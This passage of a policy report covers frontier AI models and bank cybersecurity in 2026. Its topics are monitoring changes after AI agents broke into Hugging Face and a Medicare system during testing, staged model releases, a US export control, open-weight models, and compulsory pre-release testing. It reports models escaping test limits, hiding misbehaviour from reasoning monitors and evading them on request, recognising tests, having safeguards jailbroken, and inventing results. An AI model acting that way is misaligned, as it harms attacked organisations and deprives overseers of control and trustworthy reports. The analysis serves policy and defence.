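OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response. Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

### What changed in testing

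OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest run until 28 August. It now separates risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. Automated monitors must read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

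These changes need not make the tests less informative. Testers have to switch off a model's refusals to measure its maximum ability, but they can leave the monitoring on. The new rule also covers ordinary training. A rule that covered only hacking tests would not have applied to the Medicare case.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, which did not happen in May.

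The monitors may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to mention its own misbehaviour in it. In some tests, Astra evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to. The company therefore relies mainly on training models to stay within limits. To test whether they do, it planted tempting targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked them in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. Astra did less well in AISI's simulation.

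Even very rare failures matter when there are billions of runs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. If one run in a hundred million led to a break-in, a billion runs would lead to ten.

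## Who gets the most capable models first, and does the head start help?

Technology companies and large American banks got the most capable models first, while most other financial institutions waited weeks or months. The head start is probably long enough for a bank to fix flaws in its own code, but often too short for it to get fixes from its suppliers. In June 2026, banks outside the United States learned that the American government could end their access within hours.

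### Two ways to release a model in stages

In a staged release, an AI company gives a model first to selected or verified users and later to everyone. The aim is to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. In 2026 Anthropic began with organisations it had chosen, while OpenAI began with users whose identities it had checked.

Anthropic opened Project Glasswing on 7 April. Its launch partners were mostly technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, which all had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

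Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the June expansion, said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch, so the change was less sudden than it appears from the two announcements. But Anthropic said at the launch that completely protecting any model against jailbreaks was probably impossible.

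OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone on 23 April. Two weeks later it expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets verified security workers do more with its models. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access:

| Access | Who gets it | Help with a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Refuses to write an exploit, but helps find and update affected software |
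| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Writes an exploit to check a patch in a controlled setting, but will not try it on a live system |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Also tests live systems, for authorised work |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer security tasks than GPT-5.5, and does not intend it to be much more capable. People who use the most permissive models must protect their accounts against phishing, because anyone who stole a login would get the same help.

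A bank could apply to OpenAI without waiting for an invitation. But OpenAI then has to judge who is asking, which system they want to test, and whether the system's owner has agreed. Anthropic had fewer users to check but left out many defenders.

By November the two approaches had become more alike. Anthropic was taking applications for access to Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI had at first let only a small group of testers use GPT-6 Astra for advanced security work.

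### Which financial institutions had access

JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners. The Star's *Wall Street banks try out Anthropic’s Mythos as US urges testing* (2026) reports that other large American banks had access to Mythos by mid-April or expected it within days, and that Trump administration officials were encouraging them to use the model to look for vulnerabilities. Bank of America has repaired flaws that Mythos found, so it probably had access too, directly or through a supplier.

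Anthropic also promised access to British financial institutions, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions*. Crisanto and colleagues list the New York Stock Exchange and Swift among the organisations with access after the June expansion. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Fifth Third, an American regional bank, has also joined.

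Giving the model to Swift may protect more banks than giving it to any single bank, because banks around the world depend on Swift's software. But doing so would not have stopped the Bangladesh Bank thieves, who broke into the bank's own computers.

### The export control of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American banks.

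Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. With the safeguards bypassed, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the government's order kept very little from attackers. But that evidence comes from Anthropic, whose products the government had restricted.

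On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The approved American organisations had therefore been without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign ones for at least 19 days. The suspension had ended by the time of the ESRB's July note, which still describes Glasswing as halted.

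The interruption was short, and the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. It still showed that a bank can lose access to a model however well it manages its supplier. A bank in Frankfurt that had built its code reviews around Mythos 5 would have been without its main tool on Monday, although neither the bank nor Anthropic had suffered a technical failure. If Anthropic had been able to enforce the nationality rule person by person, some members of security teams at American banks could also have lost access while their colleagues kept it.

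Switching to another American company would not have removed the risk. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The ESRB warns that EU institutions cannot count on early access to future models, and compares possible controls to past export restrictions on encryption.

A foreign bank can prepare for losing access to its main model by keeping a second one ready and storing its findings and test software where it can reach them without the main model. An open-weight model on the bank's own machines is a useful backup because its maker cannot switch it off. It would find fewer flaws than the best closed model, but over three weeks that would be a smaller problem than having no model at all.

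Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale might have helped in June, when the company and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. The scale would not bind the government, so banks could still lose access suddenly.

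### How long the head start lasts

Defenders lose their head start when criminals can get a similar model without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models matter most, because criminals can run them without anyone watching. Crisanto and colleagues report that in July AISI estimated that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models, a narrower gap than in 2025.

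The gap varies by model and skill. AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. Kimi K3 was only three months behind on The Last Ones but much further behind at writing exploits.

The head start helps a bank only if it finishes its repairs before an equally capable open-weight model arrives. Suppose the bank finds a flaw 30 days after getting the model. If the flaw is in a supplier's product, the supplier takes the customary 90 days to write a patch. The bank then needs 43 days to fix every affected machine, the median in Verizon's data for 2025. The table compares the repair date with the open-weight model's arrival, counting from 7 April and treating a month as 30 days.

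| Where the flaw is, and when the bank got access | Repaired on day | If open-weight models are 4 months behind | If they are 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own code, April | 73 | 47 days early | 137 days early |
| Supplier's product, April | 163 | 43 days late | 47 days early |
| Own code, June | 129 | 9 days late | 81 days early |
| Supplier's product, June | 219 | 99 days late | 9 days late |

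The eight weeks between the first and second groups of Glasswing partners therefore matter a lot. A bank that joined in June would have been late in dealing with the supplier's flaw, even on the longer estimate. A supplier with its own access could start sooner, so banks benefit when the companies that write their software are in the programme.

The calculation covers only one flaw, and a bank with thousands needs longer to fix them all. Bank of America was still spending heavily on repairs in the third quarter, which ended almost six months after Glasswing began. Verizon's median also leaves out flaws that organisations had not fully fixed, which were the majority in 2025.

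Each new frontier model gives banks with early access another head start. With Mythos 5.2, they can look for flaws that open-weight models may not find until 2027. But if they have not finished fixing the flaws Mythos Preview found, the new findings will add to their backlog while criminals get models as capable as Mythos Preview.

Banks outside the programme benefit from the head start when Glasswing partners repair widely used software. But each patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and a bank without early access may first hear of the flaw when the patch comes out.

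### Kimi K3.1 Pro and safeguards in open-weight models

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its maker can no longer filter their requests or ban them. The maker's best remaining option is to limit what the model learns before releasing it.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. It removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the material undid about a sixth of the improvement.

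The effect may be larger in a long attack, because the model now fails twice as often. If each score were the model's chance of completing one step, its chance of completing a ten-step attack without retries would fall from 37% to 12%. Real agents can retry, so the difference would probably be smaller.

Removing more material from the training data would have limited effect, because much of a model's hacking ability comes from its general skill with code. Anthropic says this about Mythos Preview, and the ESRB notes that developers trained such models mainly to write good code. A developer could hardly remove that skill without making the model worse at ordinary programming. A criminal group could also train a downloaded model on the missing material, or let an agent look it up online.

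The removal apparently did little to weaken the model's general performance. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 3 December. Other developers could therefore do the same without giving up much. That would make attacks harder for unskilled criminals, but a bank should still plan for capable open-weight models, because the files of K3.1 Pro have been public since 4 November and Moonshot cannot take them back.

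### Who is left out

European supervisors complained early about unequal access. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026) that euro area banks unfortunately had no access to Mythos, but that this was "not an excuse for inaction". He told them to use the AI tools they had to look for flaws, and to fix even minor flaws at once. He also wanted American banks to share what they had learned from their tests, according to Yellow's *ECB Summons 111 Eurozone Banks Over Claude Mythos Cyber Risks*. Buch gave similar advice in the ECB's *Interview with Les Echos* (2026) when the newspaper asked whether European firms were at a disadvantage.

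The advice was sensible because GPT-5.5 had done about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's first tests and had been on general sale for almost three weeks when Elderson spoke. But GPT-5.5's standard safeguards blocked some defensive work. Older models were a poor substitute, as Opus 4.6 had missed most of the flaws that Mythos Preview later found in Firefox.

The June expansion only partly addressed the complaint. Crisanto and colleagues name seven of the EU's 27 members among the countries new to Glasswing. The ESRB says access did not reach every member state, and fears that this unequal access could become permanent because most leading AI companies are American or Chinese.

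Small banks face a similar problem within each country. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, which would be true of few small lenders. The ESRB says small banks also have fewer specialists to act on what a model finds. It suggests that existing industry schemes for sharing the work of cyber defence could include frontier models.

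Small banks can also benefit through their suppliers. FIS, which sells software to banks, is moving to monthly security patches because Mythos is exposing flaws that people had missed or ignored, according to *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws* (Wong, 2026). FIS is also more than doubling its spending on cybersecurity. Its customers get the patches without needing access to Mythos, but they still have to install them.

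The main argument against wider access is that attackers would get access too. Every organisation added has employees who might misuse the model and logins that a thief might steal. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker use the model. The chance that at least one does so in a given month is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200, and almost 100% with 10,000.

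Anthropic can cut off a stolen login once it notices the theft, so the theft does less lasting harm than the release of an equally capable open-weight model. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools. Restricting access makes most sense in the first few months after a release. Once criminals can download a similar model, excluding a small bank does little to stop them and leaves the bank with weaker tools than they have.

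## Should capable models have to be tested before wide release?

Neither US federal law nor EU law requires an AI company to get government approval before it releases a frontier model. Such a rule is easiest to justify for open-weight models that are good at hacking, because nobody can recall them and most of the damage falls on people who had no say in the release. Licensing every large model is much harder to justify, since it would also slow defenders and would do little about models from abroad.

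### What the law requires now

The main American rule is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

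Developers take part voluntarily, and officials may not use these provisions to require a licence. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Banks cannot use the 30 days to patch, because that period comes before even the trusted partners receive the model. The order separately directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, including community banks, get security tools and, where appropriate, covered models.

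California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's law is a year old, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects that how the state applies it will influence rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open-weight models and to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. A voluntary code of practice under the Act lists offensive hacking among the risks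 to assess.

The developer can do the testing itself and does not need the Commission's approval to release the model. But the Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU can therefore act against a dangerous model after its release, but this works much better if the model runs on a company's servers than if people have already downloaded it.

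The newest American agreement is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. By early December the accord had led to no new laws or real enforcement, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

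### Is the American system really voluntary?

In October 2026 the legal publication Lawfare said the administration's actions had created a de facto licensing system. There is good evidence for this view. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic's two best models off the market. Crisanto and colleagues report that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. After seeing this, developers may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

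*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the order is formally voluntary but sets up substantial procedures, including the classified benchmarks and the review period. TechTarget adds that taking part may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts.

The review still differs from a licence. A company that declines it breaks no law by releasing its model, and the government lifted the export controls within three weeks. But a licensing system would normally have published standards, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Developers now face some of the pressure of a licence without these protections. Outsiders also cannot judge how well the reviews work, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

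### The case for compulsory tests

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the best-known advocate of compulsory testing, wrote in June that Trump's order should go further and require tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He cited Mythos Preview as proof that frontier models pose real risks to the financial sector, and compared the tests to the inspections aircraft must pass before flying, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He proposed that qualified outside testers examine each model's potential for cyberattacks, among other dangers.

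Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but that its powers should not be too broad. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on research and development.

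*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a wider law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. It would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. VandeHei and Allen report that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait would slow AI research but would not by itself give banks time to patch, because the company could release the model to the public in the meantime.

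The economic argument for government power is that an AI company bears only part of the harm its model does. Let *p* be the chance, given the test results, that releasing a model leads to serious attacks. Let *L* be the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of holding back a model that would have been harmless. Releasing the model costs *p* × *L* on average, and holding it back costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. Holding it back is therefore cheaper if

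*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose *C* is $100 million and *L* is $900 million. Society does better if the company holds the model back whenever the risk is above 10%. But if banks and their customers bear $850 million of the loss, the company counts only the remaining $50 million and would hold the model back only if the risk were above 67%. At a risk of 30%, an honest company that considered only its own finances would release the model, which would be the wrong decision for everyone else.

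Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards. If criminals using a hosted model cause $10 million of damage a week, a company that withdraws it after three weeks limits the total to $30 million. The same weekly damage from an open-weight model would total about $1 billion after two years.

The release of Kimi K3 shows how little authorities can now do to stop a capable model from being released. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its files by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American government institutes published a joint assessment, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks and that it could sometimes take over a weakly defended company network by itself. Neither institute had the power to stop the release.

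Critics reply that a compulsory test could give false reassurance because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report*. That is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a failure should still be taken seriously.

Woodward and Rogoyski raise a different objection, that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release and too little to how companies run and contain their models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so a check at release would have come too late. Amodei's plan covers part of this gap, because the evaluators would already be inside the company and the government could also block training.

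### The case for voluntary tests

The Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies by agreement. OpenAI proposed in June that an outside evaluator test models but have no power to block their release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Voluntary testing is faster to set up than a legal requirement. The order allowed 60 days to design the framework, whereas the EU's resilience act for banks did not apply until more than two years after its adoption. Voluntary agreements are also easier to change than laws when a new model makes a test too easy, as happened to AISI's short hacking tasks within months.

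A company's own engineers know best how to get the most out of a new model, and they have less reason to cooperate with testing if every weakness they reveal could lead to a ban. Under the order, officials can share classified assessments with developers in return for their cooperation.

VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei's reply that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." This matters a great deal for hacking because a criminal needs only one suitable model. If five companies hold back a dangerous model for a month and a sixth does not, attackers will use the sixth company's model, and the other five will lose customers to that company.

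A law requiring tests would also take time to prepare. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that policymakers have yet to define the danger thresholds and build the institutions that OpenAI's proposal depends on. Compulsory tests would need both even more, because a vague threshold does more harm when a company can lose a product over it. Voluntary tests could help develop the standards before a law makes them binding.

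Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported that by mid-July Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had each published a plan that included independent testing and an American-led body, but that they disagreed about the US government's role. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further and argued that companies should have to prove their safeguards work before their models cross the next threshold of intelligence.

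### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules for their own benefit. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that a large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed cost of testing, but that the same rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

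A bank that adapts a general model to detect fraud, and adapts it again every few months, could hardly wait for an outside test each time. Safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. A sensible rule could therefore require tests of the original model and exempt later versions unless the changes add hacking ability or weaken safeguards.

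In October Sacks had also criticised a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

A rough calculation supports him on the threshold. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10^25 operations would then take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. As chips got cheaper, more companies would cross the threshold every year. But the revenue and spending conditions in the framework Anthropic published in June would exempt nearly all start-ups. The charge of capture is therefore much stronger against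 a bill that drops those conditions.

Amodei has a commercial interest in rules that his company can afford and smaller rivals cannot. He acknowledged in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Sacks has a background in venture capital, which profits when start-ups face fewer rules. Neither man's interests show whether the rule would prevent attacks.

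Critics of gatekeeping also argue, with good reason, that a regulator can misjudge the costs of delay as badly as a company can. The public will blame an agency for an attack that uses a model it approved, but hardly anyone will notice the flaws that banks failed to find because the agency held a model back. If the agency counts only $10 million of the $100 million cost of a needless delay, the highest risk it will accept falls from 10% to about 1%, and it will block many models that society would be better off having. Letting the company release the model after a deadline, unless the agency gives specific reasons not to, would reduce this bias.

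American rules also cannot stop a company like Moonshot from publishing a model in China. A strict American law could leave criminals with a new Chinese model while American banks wait for permission to use a better one. EU rules cover every model offered on the EU market, so they apply to foreign companies that want European customers, but they do not stop a gang from downloading the files elsewhere. This objection is hard to answer without an agreement between the United States and China. It is a weaker objection to testing the very best models, as long as American companies still make most of them.

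### Should banks' defences come first?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and failures, the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, transformative technologies that they still consider "normal".

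The bank attacks in South Korea support this position better than any forecast. The attacker mainly used a cheap Chinese model with a freely available agent, so an American test of frontier models would have made no difference. Basic security fixes would have prevented much of the damage.

Blocking one release also prevents less harm if similar models will spread anyway. The open-weight model in the earlier example caused about $1 billion of damage over two years. If another developer would have released an equally capable model four to seven months later, the early release added only the damage from those months, roughly $170 million to $300 million. That is still a lot of money, and blocking the release would also prevent later damage if banks used the delay to repair their systems.

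The weakness of relying on resilience is that defences improve slowly and unevenly. Small lenders lack the staff to repair everything before the next model arrives, and customers cannot repair an unprepared bank's systems themselves. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and they favour using many kinds of defence at once, so their argument is about priorities and does not rule out testing.

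Testing AI models and repairing bank software compete more for skilled people than for money. Bank of America spent a couple of hundred million dollars in one quarter on software repairs and related work, and cancelling an AI company's tests would not have added to that budget. But an expert who spends a month trying to make a model attack a simulated bank has less time to fix software at real banks.

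### Do AI companies exaggerate the danger?

When a company warns that its product is dangerously powerful, it also advertises the product's power. Crisanto and colleagues cite a count in which Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026 and "vulnerability" 128 times, while OpenAI used them 30 and 10 times. The count is weak evidence about either company's honesty, since a company with a more dangerous model, or one that publishes more text, would also use these words more often.

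Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that because AI developers need huge sums to train their models, they mix announcements of small improvements with warnings that might count as "fear, uncertainty and doubt". Government testers' results are a better check on such warnings than word counts, because those testers have no model to sell.

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, but none had finished it. Within weeks, Mythos Preview had finished a similar attack. In the joint British and American assessment of July, leading American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, and the strongest finished in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every run on a much harder network.

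These results largely support the companies' claims about their models' technical skill, but they provide less support for warnings about what attackers will achieve with it. In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers targeted about thirty organisations and got into only a few. Outside analysts called the tools unsophisticated, and the AI sometimes invented results that people then had to check. No outside test has measured whether a model can steal money from a bank.

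Companies' actions are also better evidence than their statements. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei confirmed Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. Such a delay is expensive, although outsiders have only the company's account of why it happened.

The claim that companies exaggerate the danger of their models is a poor argument against independent testing. If they do, outside testers can show that a model is less capable than its maker suggests, and the government can let banks have it sooner.

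### What a test result could decide

An authority that receives a worrying test result can do more than approve or ban the model. The table shows the harm each choice would cause if it turned out to be wrong.

| Decision | If the model is less dangerous than the authority thinks | If it is more dangerous than the authority thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | No cost from the mistake | Criminals can use it at once, and permanently if it is open-weight |
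| Delay | Banks and other users lose useful tools for weeks | Attackers get it later, but perhaps before the safeguards are good enough |
| Restriction to vetted users | Excluded banks have to work with weaker tools | Attackers can still get in through a stolen login or a careless user |
| Warning period, then release | Banks rush repairs for little benefit and may cause outages | Banks that have not finished patching by the release date are exposed |

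A cautious authority could restrict access to a closed model at first and widen it as evidence accumulates, because it can still reverse a mistake. An open-weight release needs better evidence beforehand. To gather it, the authority could ask the developer to offer the model through its own servers for a few months first, which would show how people misuse it while the developer can still cut them off.

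A warning period makes sense only if defenders can use the model during it. Otherwise banks know that a dangerous model is coming but not which flaws it will find. Software suppliers should get access first, because they have to write the patches before banks can install them.

The best length for the period depends on how fast banks patch. In the Qualys data, companies had left 35% of cases open after 28 days. Suppose patches are ready on the first day and the open share halves every four weeks after those 28 days. It would fall to about 18% after eight weeks and 9% after twelve. Extending the period from four weeks to twelve would close about three quarters of the remaining cases, but each extra month would help less than the one before and burden users about as much.

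On these figures, 30 days would be short for banks even if they had the model from the first day, and the 90 days in the rejected draft would be closer to what they need. But the figures cover known flaws in many kinds of companies. A bank with old payment systems might need much longer, and no practical warning period would be long enough for a bank that does not patch at all.

### Disagreements about facts and about risk

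Better evidence would settle some of the dispute. Blocking a release would achieve little if open-weight models caught up within weeks, but it could achieve a lot if they stayed two years behind. Researchers can measure that lag, along with other things people disagree about: whether tests detect most of the dangerous models, how much faster banks patch when they get a warning, and how many start-ups a given threshold would affect.

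Bengio and colleagues call the problem of acting before such evidence exists an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Which mistake is worse depends partly on who it would harm.

Two people could agree that a model has a 5% chance of enabling a large attack and still disagree about its release. More testing will not settle their disagreement if it is about who has the burden of proof. One might think the company should have to show the model is safe, because bank customers never agreed to take the risk. The other might think the government should have to show it is dangerous, because a ban takes useful tools from people who have done nothing wrong.

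Making AI companies pay for part of the damage would bring their interests closer to everyone else's without giving an agency the power to block releases. In the earlier example, a company that had to cover half of the $900 million loss would hold the model back once the risk reached about 18%, instead of 67%. But victims would have to prove which model the attacker used, which investigators can seldom do. A company might also be unable to pay after a very large attack.

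National rules also leave out many of those at risk. An American agency would mainly weigh the costs to American companies and banks, and the European Commission would do the same for Europe. Bangladesh's central bank would be exposed to attacks using any model that either allowed, but would have no part in the decision.
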